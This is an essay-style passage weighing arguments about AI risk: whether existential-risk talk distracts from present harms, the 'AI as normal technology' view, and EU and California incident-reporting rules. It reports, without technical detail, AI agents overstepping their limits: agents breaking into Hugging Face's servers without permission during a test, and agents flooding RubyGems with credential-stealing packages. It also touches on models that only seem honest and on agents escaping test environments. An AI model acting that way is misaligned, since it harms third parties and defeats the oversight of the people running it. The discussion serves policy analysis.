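Dangerous discoveries are likely to come first in areas where results are easy to check reliably. Hacking is an obvious case, since an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attack on a server has worked. This may help explain why the July agents found previously unknown flaws, while Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas about biology in Anthropic's tests.

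There is no equivalent of Lean for checking designs for new biological and chemical weapons. Somebody has to make and test them, which is slow and expensive and might kill the person doing it. At one experiment a day, 5,000 attempts would take nearly 14 years. A simulation would be faster, but if it were wrong as often as the bad checker above, most of the designs it approved would still fail. So success in mathematics doesn't show that models are close to CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with new weapons. But an automated laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day would get through 5,000 in under two months, which is a good reason to monitor who has access to one.

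AI research falls between hacking and biology in how easily ideas can be tested. If a model proposes a faster way of running another model, a computer can time the new method and compare the outputs. Testing a new way of training a very large model may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so progress would be slower. Checking whether a model has become more honest is harder still, because a model that had only learned to seem honest might pass the same tests. Machine discovery could therefore improve AI systems' capabilities faster than their safety, even if the systems making the discoveries had no goals of their own. In his otherwise sceptical account, Narayanan makes an exception for a similar discontinuity.

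A dangerous agent might not need to discover anything. The July agents also relied on exposed credentials. A disease doesn't have to be new to be deadly either. Smallpox, which nobody had engineered, killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century.

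## Whether attention to one kind of risk takes it from the other

People can worry about both smallpox and a benefits system that wrongly cuts people off, but a government with few inspectors may have to choose which to check. Critics who call talk of superintelligent agents a distraction assume that the dangers of AI compete in this way, and that such talk leaves less attention for harms that models already cause. People who fear rogue agents could make the opposite complaint, that an official who has learned to think of a model as a kind of library might never ask whether it can escape its test environment.

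Both complaints are about cause and effect. Suppose newspapers printed a hundred articles about extinction last year and five about biased hiring software. That wouldn't show distraction, because they might have printed only five about hiring software even without the extinction coverage.

The answer may also differ between the public, research funders, and legislators. For the public, an experiment can test whether reading about one danger makes people worry less about another. For research, the evidence would be grants or scientists that would have gone to one field but went to the other. For legislation, it would be a bill that failed, or lost a clause, because legislators spent their time on something else.

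### What headlines do to people's worries

*Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, recounts that a *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, as its critics fear. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain.

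One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

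The existential headlines changed the average ratings by these amounts:

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

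Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the eight figures were clearly different from zero, and all three were increases. The fall of 0.42 had a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

That fall is the only sign of distraction in the table, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. The two estimates of impact are about equally precise, judging by their p-values, and they average to a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. So the headlines may have distracted people slightly, but probably not much. People in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

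Somebody can rate both dangers nine out of ten, though, whereas a foundation can't give the same dollar to two projects. We would learn more about budgets from an experiment in which people had to divide $100 between two charities. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

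Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

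No well-known study seems to have tested the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms reduces concern about existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about present harms, and a chart in their article shows that group's ratings of existential risks alongside the other groups', but they don't discuss the comparison. They have published their data, so other researchers could analyse it. Researchers would need a new experiment to find out how reading that a chatbot is like a card catalogue affects people's concern about existential risks.

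### Money and researchers

The claim that attention to one kind of risk distracts from the other is more plausible where resources are limited. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes a study that began at Princeton in spring 2022 and traced how donors built up the field of AI safety. They paid for online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research, and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million. A student could read a book about superintelligence, join a forum to discuss it, and get careers advice there that led to a job at an AI company.

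This is good evidence that money shaped AI safety, but much weaker evidence that other research lost out. Ahmed asks whether the field's ideas might crowd out other points of view, but doesn't answer. The resulting paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, deliberately doesn't study in depth the researchers who work on present harms, so it can't show what happened to them.

Funding research on catastrophic risk takes money from research on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone there. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. If a donor funds research on rogue agents with money that would have bought mosquito nets, people who study biased hiring lose nothing. But if a university gives its only vacant post to a safety researcher instead of an ethicist, ethics research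 loses a position.

The closure of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 might have helped to settle whether money for AI safety draws people away from work on present harms. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had committed large sums to AI safety and related causes through the fund that year, and it closed when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI. If the money had been drawing people away, some of them should have gone back. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which changed both fields at once and made the effect of the closure hard to isolate.

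Paper counts are a rough measure of how the two fields have fared. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 about safety, 2,959 about ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Safety research had clearly not displaced ethics research. The yearly total of such papers also rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so either field could have grown without the other shrinking.

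Growth can hide a loss, however. Suppose ethics papers had gone from 300 out of 500 to 700 out of 1,900. Their number would have more than doubled, but at their original share there would have been 1,140. The missing 440 would be a loss only if the extra safety papers came from people who would otherwise have written about ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, which makes frequent switching seem less likely but doesn't show how new students choose between the fields.

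Donors concerned about catastrophic risk can also overlook some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that donors who worry about extreme risks focus unusually heavily on technical rather than social problems. Such a donor might fund research into deceptive models but not into how a ministry could cause a famine in a province by trusting an AI model's bad summary. In that case, attention to one possible cause of catastrophe would take attention from another.

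### Legislators and civil servants

Ahmed gives the example of a 2023 White House executive order, which drew on the Defense Production Act, a law with real force, in its provisions on large AI models. Its provisions on known harms were vaguer, calling for "standards" and "guidelines". That difference matters to anyone refused a job because of a faulty system, but fear of extinction may not have caused it. Presidents have strong powers over national defence but often need Congress to act in other areas.

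*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises similar doubts about other versions of the charge, such as the claim that discussing existential risk feeds hype and investment. The paper suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which in turn made people more worried about extinction. It accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people if it was very abstract, concerned only future systems, and explicitly played down present harms.

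By that standard, the cultural-technology framing could also distract people. Farrell and Shalizi openly want to move debate away from whether AI will transform the human condition, and legislators who took this advice would presumably spend less time on rogue agents.

Farrell and Shalizi's most striking evidence for their side comes from cuts to the US civil service. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything, helped to inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked somebody close to DOGE whether firing many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most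 of those jobs anyway.

They also quote Dean Ball, who became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shortly before joining the White House, Ball wrote that a leader's orders lose something at each level of an organisation, but that managers would soon be able to give one order to millions of AI agents and have them all follow it. He noted that this technology was arriving just as Trump's party was arguing that the president should have absolute control of the executive branch.

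The anecdote shows that one person used AGI to justify the cuts, but not that this person decided anything or that the cuts would have been smaller if nobody had heard of AGI. People who already want a smaller government can find many reasons for one. Farrell and Shalizi are careful about this, calling the claims "seemingly one influence" and writing of "many overlapping causes". Memos in which officials gave AGI as their reason would be better evidence, as would data showing that policy analysts, whose work a chatbot might do, lost their jobs more often than equally unpopular officials whose work it couldn't do.

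Using this example against people who fear rogue agents has another problem. The person close to DOGE expected AI to replace civil servants without trouble, and Ball imagined agents that do exactly as they are told. Someone who thought AI systems might turn on their makers would be horrified by the idea of firing the experts and giving the systems their jobs. Farrell and Shalizi would answer that the hope and the fear come from the same myth, and warnings that AGI is near may indeed help convince others to plan for it. But the example counts mainly against the hope that AI will replace experts without trouble.

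If the cuts removed people who understood AI, they also hurt work on both kinds of risk. A government needs experts to find out why a benefits system is rejecting the wrong people and to judge whether a new model is safe to release.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor look for measures that would help regardless of who turns out to be right. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to print. So they don't rely on classifying AI as a cultural technology, though they share that framing's doubts about superintelligence.

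Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, their term for roughly what rogue-agent risk covers, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation won't tell us whether it will happen. Calling a risk speculative is therefore a reason to study it, and doesn't mean the risk is imaginary. The overseer weighing up precautions had to put a number on the risk of misalignment, but Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to, arguing that there are no similar past cases to count and no precise model to calculate from.

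Their main reason for doubt is that organisations don't trust new machines with important decisions straight away. A robot that broke traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a sensible account of how companies buy machinery, but testing a system before trusting it only helps if the test can contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without permission during a test.

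Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, which means being able to limit the damage from a shock whatever caused it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password. A model can't distinguish a thief's request for a persuasive email from a marketing department's, so they would put most of the effort into spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. The same defences work against a model acting on its own. If nobody had left Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, the July agents would have had a harder time, whatever caused their behaviour.

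Resilience could still fail against systems that find flaws faster than people can repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same systems to find the flaws first, as they have long done with automated testing tools. This reply is more convincing for a large software company than for a village school. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

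Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Even so, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes how members of the two groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control of things like data centres or nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that governments need more technical experts.

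Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if AI could do virtually everything the best humans can within the next decade. The two groups still disagree about what would happen then. The *AI 2027* group expects other safeguards to stop working as systems become superhuman, which would make alignment essential. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* traces the groups' biggest disagreement to its members' belief that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years. Both groups forecast that AI wouldn't be able to work alone for long periods until it matched the best humans at virtually everything. That already looks doubtful, because some of the July agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

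In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides want. This is some evidence against the charge that each concern distracts legislators from the other. If distraction were the main obstacle, measures that served both concerns should have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a system in which too many people can block a decision.

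### Laws that serve both concerns, and laws that don't

Incident reporting looks like the easiest measure for the two kinds of risk to share, though the details matter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. On its face, one duty could cover both a model that made an employer discriminate and a model that shut down a power station.

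The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why this works less well than it sounds. Legislators wrote the definition for AI products with particular uses, then applied it to general models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition fits the July attack badly because the agents damaged nothing physical. The European Commission has published guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face but not an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public store of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

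California's law, SB 53, has the opposite origin, because legislators wrote it with catastrophe in mind. A model's escape from control therefore counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt or killed, and another category of incident starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the law will therefore often not cover an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company. People who fear catastrophe would want to be warned of such an event. The law is also of little use to somebody who has wrongly lost their benefits. An executive order has told state officials to recommend a broader definition of an incident. The institute wants one based on observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm.

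Outside audits can serve both concerns if auditors look for both kinds of problem. The AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but developers may judge their own models too generously. An outside auditor with a month could still spend all of it checking whether a model can break into servers, and never discover that it rejects disabled applicants. A government can ease this competition for the auditor's time by paying for another month.

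Limits on autonomous deployment mostly help with both kinds of risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts important decisions that machines make without human involvement. This protects people who are refused a loan by a computer, but it wouldn't have restricted the July agents, which weren't making decisions about anyone. A rule that kept agents from running a power grid without human approval would cover more, because an incompetent agent and a disobedient one could both cut off a hospital's electricity. However, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rules shouldn't treat every decision as either fully automated or not, because that would discourage new kinds of human oversight in between.

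The two concerns do conflict over competition. If a hundred government offices rely on one company's model, they share its mistakes and the company gains power over them. Governments can reduce this danger by encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. But nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous, and people who fear rogue agents would often prefer a few closely watched developers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness but admit that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course.

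By contrast, American export controls on advanced chips limit who can build the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them a modest measure, but think restrictions of this kind can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. A hospital could still benefit from that delay if someone used the time to repair its computers.
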